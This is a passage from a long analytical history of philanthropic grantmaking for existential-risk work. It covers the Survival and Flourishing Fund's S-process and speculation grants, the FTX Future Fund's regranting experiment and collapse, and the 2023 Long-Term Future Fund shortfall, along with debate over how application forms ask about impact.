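Most of the money went to organisations that presented themselves as part of effective altruism, although the fund has no formal connection with the movement. Mowshowitz partly blamed a shortage of time. The recommenders held four meetings that lasted hours, read applications and spoke to some applicants, but they still relied on what they already thought of people, and made some six- and seven-figure grants after very little investigation. Kagan's similar account of the Long-Term Future Fund makes Mowshowitz's more believable, though Mowshowitz was describing a single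 round and already had deep disagreements with effective altruism before it began. He was a recommender again in 2024 and 2025.

### Shared favourites and harmful grants

Mowshowitz saw many opportunities for people to act strategically, though he thought they had resisted them. Suppose recommenders A and B have $50,000 each, and both think the best use of it is W, which needs only $50,000. A's second choice is P and B's is Q. If A goes first and is honest, A pays for W and B pays for Q. If A instead pretends to prefer P and pays for that, B pays for W, so P is funded instead of Q and A gets both favourites.

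He suggested funding the projects that most recommenders would support before dividing up the rest of the money, so that nobody would gain by waiting for someone else to pay. In 2024 the fund added a related mechanism, a simulated "synthetic mean recommender" that allocates a share of the money using the average of everyone's functions. Averaging requires a common scale, so the fund weights the functions to give each person equal influence. In 2025 this simulated recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research organisation FAR AI. The donor still decides beforehand how much money to allocate by the average, so the mechanism only partly removes the incentive to hold back.

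Harmful grants are harder to deal with. In 2021 the software treated a recommender who thought a project was useless the same as one who thought it was dangerous. Mowshowitz wanted people to be able to enter negative values that everyone could see. The recommenders did have one formal power, to keep a grant off the public list, though the fund would still make it. They unanimously gave up this power, because otherwise their silence about a grant would have looked like approval.

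By 2023 the fund was instead marking a grant with an asterisk for each recommender who wanted to disown it publicly. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio with two asterisks. A committee that needed general agreement would probably have refused it. The grant shows that the fund lets recommenders back their own choices even when other recommenders object.

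### Speculation grants and impact futures

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is too long for some applicants. The fund therefore also regrants through people it calls speculators. Each has a budget, funded entirely by Tallinn, and can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million in February 2025, up from $4 million at the start.

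A speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on what later recommenders think of the grants. The fund records each grant as an "impact future", by loose analogy with a contract whose value depends on a later price. In the fund's example, a speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, leaving her $150,000.

The recommenders in the next round then value that grant in "first dollars", meaning in comparison with the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round. A dollar that does half as much good counts as 50 cents. Suppose they value the $50,000 at 33,000 first dollars. Tallinn also decides how much to put back into speculators' budgets in total, and the software divides that sum in proportion to the value of their grants:

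amount returned = value of this grant × (total returned / value of all the grants)

If Tallinn returns three times the total value, Alice's budget gets back 3 × $33,000, or $99,000, giving her $249,000 to recommend. If the recommenders had valued her grant at only 10,000 first dollars, her budget would have got back $30,000, giving her $180,000 to recommend. Alice never receives any money herself. If she is also a recommender, the software leaves out her own values when it assesses her grant.

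The Beta Institute keeps the $50,000 whatever happens. If the later round recommends $80,000 for it, Tallinn gives another $30,000. If the round recommends $20,000, he gives nothing more.

The fund therefore judges Alice's record as a grantmaker, and doesn't have to decide whether the Beta Institute forecast its own impact accurately. Applicants don't have to predict things that nobody can predict. But her record consists of other evaluators' opinions a few months later, long before anyone could know whether the work reduced a risk. Alice can enlarge her budget by guessing what the next recommenders will like. If they share a mistaken view about what is useful, she does better by sharing it. The fund says she is free to support things they probably won't value, but her budget will shrink if she does.

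Another problem, which a commenter raised on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's earlier announcement of the programme, is that an impact future apparently can't be worth less than zero. A $50,000 grant might have a 10 per cent chance of returning $600,000 to the speculator's budget and a 90 per cent chance of returning nothing. On average it would return $60,000, so a speculator who wants a bigger budget should make it, even if the project would usually do serious harm when it failed. The formula gives speculators no reason to hold back, but they may still show restraint because they have reputations to protect and because Tallinn or an adviser to the fund selects them.

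Speculation grants have also become the main way into the S-process. Under the 2026 rules, only applicants who receive one are guaranteed consideration. Over 95 per cent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. That figure leaves out applications that recommenders never evaluated, so it isn't a success rate. Recommenders can add an application that no speculator has supported, but they rarely do.

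About half of the organisations on the fund's 2024 list had received speculation grants of $10,000 or $20,000. The median recommendation was far larger, so the main benefit of these small grants was probably admission to the round. The requirement still follows the single-backer principle, since one speculator is enough, but an applicant now needs backing first from a speculator and then from a recommender whom the donor trusts.

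### The rounds since 2019

The fund's rounds have grown quickly, and every year since 2023 they have exceeded the top of its estimates. Most of these figures come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. For years with two rounds, the table shows their total.

| Year | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
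| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024, main round | $5–15 million | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026, main round | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own recommenders and Tallinn as its largest donor. In 2024 the fund also ran a $4.1 million round for hardware that could help enforce rules on AI. Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an EA Forum analysis based on the websites of 89 recipients, puts AI's share in 2025 at 86 per cent and biosecurity's at 7 per cent.

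Dustin Moskovitz's arrival explains much of the jump in 2026. The grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn. About $9 million of Tallinn's total is in matching pledges, which he pays only if the organisation raises money from other donors. The two men's allocations to the same project could be very different. Dovetail got $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz, while Oath Technologies got $2.7 million from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz. These gaps don't necessarily mean that they disagreed about a project, because money from one donor makes additional money from the other less valuable.

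### Separate tracks

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its recommenders into three tracks. Six people served on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with preventing AI from concentrating authority, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with using AI to give more power to people who have little. Applicants could flag their work for either specialised track, but every recommender could fund any eligible application. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the 2025 announcement give the amounts each group recommended.

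| Source of recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $1.69 million | $3.58 million |

The fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025. The track's three members directed almost as much as the six on the Main Track, and more than the $11.8 million that went to all applications flagged for freedom. The track names are therefore a poor guide to where the money went. The fund said that recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the distinctions meant less that year.

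More than a third of the 2025 recipients got money from only one track, not counting any from the synthetic mean recommender. The Freedom Track supplied $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation. This fits a process that lets a few enthusiasts get a project funded, but the tracks that gave nothing didn't necessarily dislike the project. They may have rated it highly and found that somebody else had already paid for what it needed.

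The Fairness Track gives clearer evidence that the choice of recommenders affects who gets funded. Of the nine organisations on the 2024 list without a speculation grant, eight received money from this track, including university groups at Brown and Berkeley. Without the track, most of these organisations would probably have received little or nothing from the fund.

For 2026 the fund kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million planned for each. The new rounds have their own recommenders with relevant expertise, and the fund hoped these rounds would reach organisations that earlier ones had tended to miss.

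### Using the functions again

Once recommenders have entered their functions, the fund can calculate how they would allocate more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million for *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The first $5 million followed Tallinn's existing functions for deferring to each recommender, and the software divided the other $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to those functions. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger one.

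Another donor can use such a list without holding a new competition or asking anyone for another statement of impact, but would be relying on Tallinn's choice of recommenders and on how much he trusted each of them. Lightcone Commons, which completed its first round in 2026, lets each donor choose which evaluators to defer to. It also helps donors who want to support the same project split the cost.

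## 2022: The FTX Future Fund tests open calls and regranting

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund set aside more than $100 million for regranting, which means giving outside individuals a budget to make grants at their own discretion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does the same with its speculators on a much smaller scale. In the same months, the Future Fund ran an open call, in which anyone could apply with any project in its fields, and compared the two methods.

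The Future Fund launched at the end of February with a team of four, led by Nick Beckstead, who had run the Long-Term Future Fund's first rounds and worked at Open Philanthropy. It planned to give away $100 million to $1 billion in 2022 and had no specialist in charge of any field. Its main aim for the year was to run "bold and decisive tests" of four ways of giving that could grow very large: open applications, regranting, prizes, and recruiting founders for projects it wanted. If the decentralised methods failed, it expected to choose more of the projects itself.

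The fund published a long list of projects it hoped somebody would start, and offered $5,000 for each new idea it added (Future Fund, 2022). It was keenest on "massively scalable" projects, those that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By publishing the list, the fund did some of the applicants' reasoning for them, much as 80,000 Hours did for its readers. It had already decided that the listed projects were worth doing, so an applicant who chose one mainly had to show that they could carry it out.

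### What the form asked

Applicants had three weeks, until 21 March. The fund asked them to describe their project in under 100 words and to say whether it fell within one of the fund's areas of interest, adding that it was fine if it didn't. Both questions appear in the application that Manifold Markets, which runs a website for betting on future events, posted on the EA Forum. The fund also asked how much money a year the project could "plausibly productively use at maximum scale down the road". One applicant couldn't tell whether this meant revenue, grants or the value of the social benefit. Applicants also had to answer "what's the most impressive thing you've done?", and the fund confirmed that it meant in their whole career. Founders of new organisations had to send a one-minute video.

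These questions are about the size of the project and the quality of the person. In June the team said that if it held another call, it would consider asking applicants to write more concretely about what they would do and "how they think it will increase the odds that humanity survives" and flourishes. Applicants in March had evidently not explained this well enough. Vagueness was one of the team's most common complaints, and it found first drafts and prototypes much more interesting than abstract descriptions.

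Two people reviewed every application, according to Beckstead's *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022). Two or more experts in the field also read most of the applications the fund later supported. The team made rough cost-effectiveness estimates for only a minority of decisions, usually when its members disagreed about a large grant or a whole area. For the rest, Beckstead kept some standard figures in mind, such as how large each catastrophic risk was and how much anyone could do about it. He gave a lot of weight to whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete and promising the plans were, and how fast the budget could sensibly grow. Reviewers therefore judged a path to impact but worked out its last steps themselves.

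### How regranting worked

The Future Fund started its regranting programme by inviting 21 people and offering them budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend in about six months. It wanted people who would find grants it was likely to miss, and it favoured those who didn't already have easy access to money. In early April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000. It also gave more than 50 "grant recommenders" a short form for suggesting grants, but no budget. It chose partly at random who joined which programme.

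Regrantors had to come up with ideas for grants, talk to the recipients and take responsibility for the quality of the grants. They then sent recommendations to the Future Fund, which checked them mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on how many grants they made and how good it thought those grants were. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later chose to support the same projects itself, which gave regrantors a reason to guess what the fund would like.

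Under this system, a recipient had to convince only the regrantor, and could do so in conversation. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and wrote to offer him money to work on biosecurity policy. The regrantor had worked out why Leach's work might matter before Leach asked for anything. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, so Leach could accept it before a law firm's offer expired. According to the fund, Leach would have had a career in a law firm rather than in policy without the regrantor. This is a clear case of a funder moving someone into policy work, though in biosecurity rather than AI.

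Some regrantors did demand a written path to impact. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, held its own competition with Future Fund money. It planned to make about 20 grants of $10,000 to $500,000 and designed its first form to take 20 minutes. It warned that it was unlikely to fund a project without a "sufficiently plausible mechanism" for greatly benefiting humanity's future. Applicants had to describe this mechanism in up to five sentences, and could use at most three for any other answer. They also had to name the most likely reason their project would fail.

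The Unjournal's *Clearer Thinking Regrants for Unjournal* (2022) is a draft of one such application. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in public, and the Future Fund had already turned it down. It planned to recruit a team, run a pilot, publicise the evaluations, and build enough prestige to replace traditional journals. In the fifth step, better research would lead to better policy and philanthropy, "reducing existential risk" along the way. The first three steps are specific enough to check within a year or two. The fourth would transform academic publishing, and the fifth combines several large changes in one sentence. The answer about how the project might fail is more useful to a reviewer because it identifies two early weak points: authors might refuse to take part, and good evaluators might be hard to find.

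Clearer Thinking evaluated more than 630 proposals and chose 37 finalists. It then invited the public to look for mistakes, offering $13,000 in prizes for arguments or evidence that changed its mind about 28 of the finalists, or for accurate predictions of which of them it would fund. Clearer Thinking checked these proposals much more closely than the Future Fund checked most regrants, but forecasters were predicting what the judges would choose, so the results couldn't show whether the projects would work.

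### The June update

In its first report on open calls and regranting, the Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments by mid-June. The averages and percentages below are calculated from its rounded totals, so some columns don't quite add up.

| | Regranting | Open call | Chosen by staff | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 | 262 |
| Total | $31 million | $27 million | $73 million | $132 million |
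| Average | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9 million | $504,000 |
| Number for AI | 60 | 15 | 1 | 76 |
| Total for AI | $11 million | $5 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| AI's share of the money | 35% | 19% | 7% | 15% |

The total is already higher than the roughly $100 million that the EA Forum's entry on the fund gives as its lifetime total. The entry may leave out investments in companies, or money that the fund promised but never paid.

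Staff awarded more than half of the money in the ordinary way, rather than through the open call or regranting that the fund was testing. The largest of these grants were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. AI got less money than either biological risks or effective altruism. Regrantors favoured AI more than the staff did, and made most of the AI grants.

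The Future Fund was most excited about regranting. It thought that most of the regrants were opportunities it wouldn't otherwise have known about, and that they were about as good as its other grants. It would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, without giving much weight to the regrantor's opinion. It relied heavily on the regrantor's judgment for the rest, about $6 million. Unlike the S-process, regranting at the Future Fund was therefore mostly a way to find projects, not a way to get past other evaluators' doubts.

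By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their full budgets and received more. The fund had expected disputes over who got a budget and how large it was, and was pleased that there were few.

The fund called the open call "fine" but was less excited about it. The call had taken about twice as long as the team hoped, and the team thought its other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time. Two reviewers read each of about 1,700 applications, or about 49 readings for each of the 69 grants. A commenter asked whether the comparison with regranting counted regrantors' hours. The fund's figure for regranting covered only its own team's time, so some of the saving may have come from moving work to other people. But the comparison also left out the time that some 1,630 unsuccessful applicants spent on the open call.

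The first reader's score, out of ten, was a good guide to whether an application would be funded. About 20 per cent of applications scored 6 or more, and the fund supported 18 per cent of those, accounting for about 61 of the 69 grants. Another 23 per cent scored 4 or 5, and only about one in 100 of those were funded. The team still spent a lot of its time debating borderline cases, and planned to spend less if it repeated the exercise.

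The fund was most disappointed by who applied. It had hoped to attract founders of technology companies who had read about catastrophic risks but weren't yet working on them. Most of the promising applications instead came from people already in its fields or in effective altruism. Some applicants also misunderstood its request for scalable projects and asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, when the fund wanted projects that would start small and grow if they did well. Many others seemed to have forced their existing work to fit the fund's areas of interest.

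The first of these results is weak evidence about open calls in general. One commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone outside effective altruism with a full-time job to hear about the call and design a new project. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but hadn't heard of the fund until mid-April.

### The reasons given for AI grants

The update usually describes an AI grant in a sentence or two. The largest regrant, $5 million, went to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model. The fund explained that this would contribute to research on "scaling human supervision" through process-based systems. In such a system, people check an AI's steps as well as its answer, so they may be able to supervise work that is too hard for them to judge by its results. The fund gave a short path to impact, but left out the step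 where companies building the most powerful models adopt the method.

A regrantor recommended $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists, which advises the US government on science. The money was to pay a researcher and an assistant to work on AI policy and high-skill immigration for three years. The update gives no further reason for the grant and no details of which officials they were supposed to influence or what they would recommend, although the regrantor may have explained this privately.

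Through its open call, the fund awarded $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work with students and collaborators on the theory of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment. The fund singled this out as a project it might not otherwise have considered. That is a reason to value the open call, but it doesn't explain how the mathematics would reduce a risk. Published reasons like this are much less detailed than the Long-Term Future Fund's early write-ups. They describe the work the FTX Future Fund supported but leave readers to infer most of the path to impact.

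### Haste, networks and ambition

By May, people in effective altruism were complaining that the Future Fund spent too freely. The fund had announced regranting on the day it launched, but the blog Astral Codex Ten later joked that it had appointed regrantors because it "couldn't spend their money fast enough". Beckstead replied to the complaints that a typical grant needed a recommendation, a check for risks, the support of a second staff member and an independent final approval, and that the fund consulted technical experts where relevant. More than a dozen outside advisers helped, many of them from Open Philanthropy, so the two funders' opinions were not independent. Beckstead agreed that the fund had explained itself too little and that its emphasis on speed had added to the concern.

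The Future Fund didn't tell rejected applicants why it had turned them down. Ferenc Huszár, a commenter, doubted that a team could judge 1,700 proposals well enough to allocate $100 million or more and yet be unable to tell applicants what was wrong with theirs. Another commenter suggested a few standard replies, including one saying that reviewers lacked confidence in the applicant's theory of change or founding team. Without such feedback, applicants couldn't know whether to rewrite their argument or find different colleagues.

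Beckstead answered that good feedback would take a small team a lot of time, and that among so many strangers a few would respond with lawsuits or public attacks. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours agreed, and said he would probably prefer a 20 per cent chance of a grant without feedback to a 10 per cent chance with it. His figures were only illustrative, and a quicker way of giving feedback might not have reduced the number of grants. John Maxwell, who had worked at the recruitment company TripleByte, said its interviewers ticked boxes to add ready-made paragraphs to each rejection, which took about 30 seconds. At that rate, once somebody had written the paragraphs, the fund could have answered all of its rejected applicants in about 14 hours. Maxwell added that TripleByte's fear of lawsuits had proved greatly exaggerated.

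The complaint about networks is harder to answer. On launch day, one commenter predicted that a small team reading short proposals quickly would favour eminent people and well-known organisations. Regranting was partly meant to correct this, since regrantors would know people whom the staff didn't. But the fund kept the regrantors' names secret. Defenders of the policy said that a public list would flood regrantors with requests and tempt people to tailor proposals to particular regrantors. The secrecy put outsiders at a disadvantage, because once the open call closed, somebody who knew no regrantor had few ways to get funding apart from competitions such as Clearer Thinking's.

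Beckstead defended the early emphasis on ambition because he thought the community needed more of it. The fund's results suggest that asking about maximum scale encouraged people to request large sums without showing that they could use them well.

### The collapse

Peter Wildeford, commenting on Beckstead's post in May, asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could damage effective altruism. Nobody from the fund replied. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the Future Fund's team resigned.

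Some grantees had never received part or all of the money the fund had promised them. Open Philanthropy invited those working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community to apply to it instead. One person assumed they would have to submit a new proposal, with its "pathway to impact" and evidence that it would succeed. Another, who had filled in Open Philanthropy's form, replied that the instructions were to write nothing new and attach only what applicants had already sent to the Future Fund. This spared people who had just lost their income extra work, and it meant that Open Philanthropy began with the case they had made to another funder. A grantee whom a regrantor had found through conversation may have had little to attach.

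Grantees who had been paid had to worry about clawbacks, in which the people managing a bankruptcy try to recover money that the company paid out before it failed. American law allows them to go back at least two years for some kinds of payment, and the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so none of its grants was old enough to be clearly safe. Some grantees wanted to return the money to FTX's creditors and customers, and others wanted to leave it unspent until they knew whether they would have to return it. Both groups needed new funding for work they had already started, just as the Long-Term Future Fund was also running short of money.

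FTX's collapse ended the test before anyone could compare outcomes. The fund had planned a systematic review of the regranting programme in October and was developing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of its grants. In June, the fund's enthusiasm for regranting was based on about ten weeks of the full programme, and it had said that it was too early to judge the new projects and people.

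One commenter on the June update had proposed a better test. The fund could compare applications that scored just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. These should be nearly equal in quality, so if the funded ones had achieved much more a few years later, the grants would be the likely reason. The fund could also use the fact that it had selected regrantors partly at random, or approve some borderline applications by lottery. Each method requires following up the rejected projects too, and by the end of the year there was no longer a team to do it.

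### Regranting after the Future Fund

Manifund, a charity linked to Manifold Markets, revived regranting in 2023 and credited the Future Fund with pioneering it. Donors divide their money among regrantors of their choice, so regrantors can't be anonymous. People looking for money can also post a project on the site for any donor or regrantor to support. Regrantors must explain each grant in writing, which is closer to Open Philanthropy's early practice than to an application form because the person giving the money makes the case. Manifund's staff check only that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission.

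Manifund's sums were far smaller than the Future Fund's. In its draft *OpenPhil Grant Application*, Manifund (2023) reported raising about $2.4 million, including $0.5 million from the Future Fund, and committing about $0.8 million. It wanted to give new regrantors $50,000 to $400,000 each, and proposed larger budgets for those who performed well, to reward good grants and build a record of each person's judgment.

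*Who we'd like as regrantors*, a guide to a more recent programme, describes changing a promising young person's career as one of the best things regranting can do. The programme seeks people with unusual and well-founded views on AI, and the guide's examples include Oliver Habryka, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Richard Ngo, a former grantee of the fund. Ideally, a regrantor would have at least five hours a month for the work.

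## 2023: Money runs short and applicants object to the impact question

After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, many projects were looking for money, and the Long-Term Future Fund soon had too little for all the applications its managers wanted to support. It was getting more applications, and thought they were better than before, but donations from the public had fallen to little more than $100,000 a month. In an appeal at the end of August 2023, Parikh and Zhang blamed the fall on the FTX crash, the needs of other organisations, and a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. That summer, applicants and funders also argued publicly over the way application forms asked for a path to impact.

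### The size of the gap

Caleb Parikh and Linch Zhang, another of the fund's managers, wanted it to spend $1 million a month on grants for six months, plus $200,000 for its share of running costs, or $6.2 million in all. They expected about $700,000 in donations without an appeal. Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match stopped at $3.5 million, so it would cover only the first $1.75 million. To reach the target, the fund needed another $2 million from the public:

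$0.7 million + $2 million + $3.5 million = $6.2 million

By 13 September it had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, which would fund about $550,000 of grants a month. EA Funds reported that donors had used up the match by 21 December.

The fund dealt with the shortage partly by delaying grants. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), it said it had put on hold roughly the lowest 40 per cent of grants above its bar. A reader replied that one applicant hadn't known about this and now suspected their own application was on hold. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang explained that the managers were holding some applications until money arrived and trying to pass them to other funders, and that both slowed replies.

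Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. One questioner asked why Open Philanthropy didn't make these grants itself. A grantmaker there, speaking personally, answered that only about 10 per cent of the fund's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research at the time, and only one person working full-time on such grants. Some applicants therefore went without money even though the fund's managers liked their projects and no other funder had considered those projects.

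Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. A commenter replied that the fund should therefore pay part of each grant immediately, support more people, and pay the rest when donations recovered. A fund manager objected that independent researchers with only three months of funding would spend much of that time looking for jobs, and that some would leave for universities or companies.

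### What each budget would buy

To show donors what their money would fund, the fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* in August. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-ranked. He and Zhang picked some at random from each budget level, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional examples. Each row below lists projects that the fund would probably support with that budget but not with the budget in the row above.

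| Budget for six months | Funding bar | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science graduate to look for new ways in which AI models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety; $50,000 for a consultant to advise a US think tank on a new division for existential risk |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a machine learning graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher; $2,500 for a paper on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety |
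| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science graduate whose earlier retraining grant had produced no substantial results |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security, focusing on AI and geopolitics |

On the fund's scale from −5 to +5, the bar for funding was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post came out. The budget at that point was somewhere between the second and third rows. An application scoring 2.3 would have passed in October 2022 and failed a few months later with the same project and path to impact, so applicants who took a rejection in 2023 as a judgment on their argument may have been wrong.

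The ranking is less exact than it looks in the table. Parikh and Zhang warned that managers scored carefully only for applications near the funding bar, because they were mainly deciding whether a grant would pass. A commenter added that choosing applications at random gives a $2,000 grant the same chance of appearing as a $169,000 one, but that donors should care about where most of the money goes.

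Zhang also described a typical borderline case, in which a student or recent graduate of a leading university wants to do independent research and a mentor is excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. He thought the median application of this kind fell a little below 2.5. More signs of dedication, a better track record or evidence of exceptional talent would improve his impression, while evidence of deceit or reckless behaviour would harm it. He did not list a better-written path to impact among the things that would help, although the managers in his example had found the proposal itself unconvincing.

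The master's degree in conflict and security, the example closest to ordinary preparation for a policy career, appears only in the last row. One altered example isn't enough to conclude that the fund rejected such degrees as a rule, but someone who wanted to enter government this way in 2023 had good reason to look for another funder.

### Lightspeed Grants and the wording of the question

In June 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation Habryka runs, launched Lightspeed Grants as an offshoot of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightspeed began with $5 million, mainly from Jaan Tallinn, and about five evaluators who used a version of the S-process. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) complained that existing applications were needlessly complicated and that applicants could wait months for an answer. He wanted a form that took one or two hours, in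 which applicants mainly explained why their project was good and why they were suited to it. Lightspeed promised most applicants an answer within 60 days, and those with urgent requests could ask for one within 14. It received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million.

Even this simplified form included the impact question. Applicants had to answer "What impact will [your project] have on the world?" They then had to state the project's goal, explain how they would tell whether they had reached it, and answer "what is the path to impact?" The Long-Term Future Fund used the same wording. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked organisations for their plan for "improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing".

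Elizabeth, a researcher who had applied to all three, published *Grant applications and grand narratives* on 2 July, four days before Lightspeed's deadline. She thought funders were right to look for projects with a chance of enormous success. But she complained that the question made narrow, useful projects look "small and sad", and gave her an urge to claim more impact, with more certainty, than she believed in.

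Parikh, speaking for himself, doubted that many people read the question this way. He thought most took it to mean something like "what are the expected consequences of your project?", and the answers he saw didn't usually sound like grand narratives. In 2024 an application assessor for the EA Infrastructure Fund, its sister fund, listed an unclear theory of change as a common mistake and said applicants had very rarely thought too much about their path to impact.

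These observations contradict Elizabeth less than they seem to. An applicant can exaggerate the final benefit and still think too little about the steps before it. Parikh saw answers only from people who had applied, so he couldn't tell from them how many others had been put off. He accepted that the fund might be losing such people but thought it unlikely, partly because he knew of nobody who had given this feedback before.

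### Who applies and who gets chosen

Elizabeth argued that the question puts off people who value the work for its own sake. Several people urged a friend of hers who organised community events to apply for funding, but the friend enjoyed organising and felt bad about justifying it as a way to reduce existential risk. Elizabeth thought such people might do the job better because they cared about the participants, and that they would free people motivated by existential risk, who are scarce, to do something else.

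This point, if true, was among those that worried Parikh most. He would have liked to support people who did useful work for other reasons, but was pessimistic about finding them through an open application. People motivated by the cause had also led most of the productive community building he knew of. He thought that funders should instead specify the work they wanted or approach people directly, though this helps only if a funder has already thought of the work.

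Elizabeth also argued that the question favours dishonest people, who can write whatever story the funder wants. Stuart Buck, who had made grants at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, agreed. He preferred to look for talented people already working on an important problem, perhaps in their spare time, who mainly lacked money. Seth Herd, a researcher whose career had mostly depended on US government grants, replied that every funder wants a lot of impact for its money, so applicants will be tempted to exaggerate on any application form. He said that much of a reviewer's job is to notice when they do.

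Herd is right that rewording the question can't remove the temptation to give a false answer, but it can affect how easily reviewers catch one. They can check within months whether 20 people took a blood test, but nobody can check a claim about humanity's chances of survival. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought applicants should be honest even if it reduced their chances of a grant. Ruth Seleo answered in 2026 that if dishonest applicants are more likely to get grants, asking for honesty just means truthful applicants lose, so the system has to change.

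The question may also disadvantage people who underestimate themselves, since reviewers can discount boasts in an application but can't fund someone who was too intimidated to apply. Funders try to solve this by encouraging everyone to apply. Elizabeth considered that unfair to people with mediocre projects, who spend hours on applications that will never succeed. Parikh agreed that applying is intimidating but didn't think this question was worse than other questions about the project.

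Finally, Elizabeth thought the question favored people who knew the funders. She had recently told Lightspeed that a project would improve reasoning in effective altruism, without explaining why that would be good, and it worked. She felt she could leave this out because she understood the judges and because Lightspeed had said it would ask follow-up questions. Someone with an equally good project who didn't know the judges might not have known how much to explain.

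Herd, by contrast, said his government grants had required no explicit reasoning about impact, and he considered this disastrous. Applicants competed on their knowledge of the agency and its likely reviewers, who favoured projects that sounded good to people already doing similar work. He had found funders in effective altruism far better because they cared about how a project would have an impact.

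Herd is one grantee describing his own field, but his argument is plausible and consistent with Elizabeth's. An outsider can't win reviewers over with a good argument if the funder asks for no reasoning. If the funder asks for reasoning without saying how much, insiders can guess better than outsiders what will be enough. A funder could avoid both problems by asking applicants for the steps up to a stated goal and telling them they needn't justify the goal itself.

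### What the question does to beliefs and plans

Elizabeth also worried that having to choose between exaggerating and going unfunded would damage people's thinking. Parikh asked whether she meant that people would be less likely to apply if they thought they had to make large claims, or that funders would be too receptive to inflated claims and so support more people who reason badly. Zhang instead thought she meant that people inflate their claims to get money and then adopt false beliefs to support them. He called this a treatment effect rather than a selection effect.

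Suppose 20 of a fund's 100 applicants exaggerate, and exaggerating makes an applicant three times as likely to get one of its 20 grants. On average, between eight and nine grants will go to people who exaggerate. This is a selection effect, because it changes who gets funded without changing what anyone believes. Now suppose 30 of the honest applicants also write inflated answers and come to believe them. This is a treatment effect, and it can harm even people who never get a grant, because they may spend years on a project they have talked themselves into.

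Reviewers who are better at spotting exaggeration can reduce the selection effect immediately, but they can reduce the treatment effect only if applicants know that exaggeration no longer works. A fund could look for both effects by giving applicants one of two forms at random, comparing who finished each form, and later asking all the applicants in confidence how much impact they really expected.

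Elizabeth answered that she was worried about both. She used "model" to mean an understanding of how a project works that improves as results come in. She ranked a good model with an ambitious goal first, a good model with a modest goal second, and a mediocre model with a grand goal last. She thought that funders who rewarded grand goals too much would choose people with worse models and also make people's models worse.

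In the LessWrong discussion of *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Elizabeth said that gentle encouragement to think about scale had helped her, because she might otherwise have dabbled too much. But the large rewards for vision had pushed her to "fake vision", which she thought had slowed her down. In 2022 several people offered her open-ended money, then asked her to commit to specific, easily understood projects. She turned the offers down because she had not had time to decide which projects she wanted to do.

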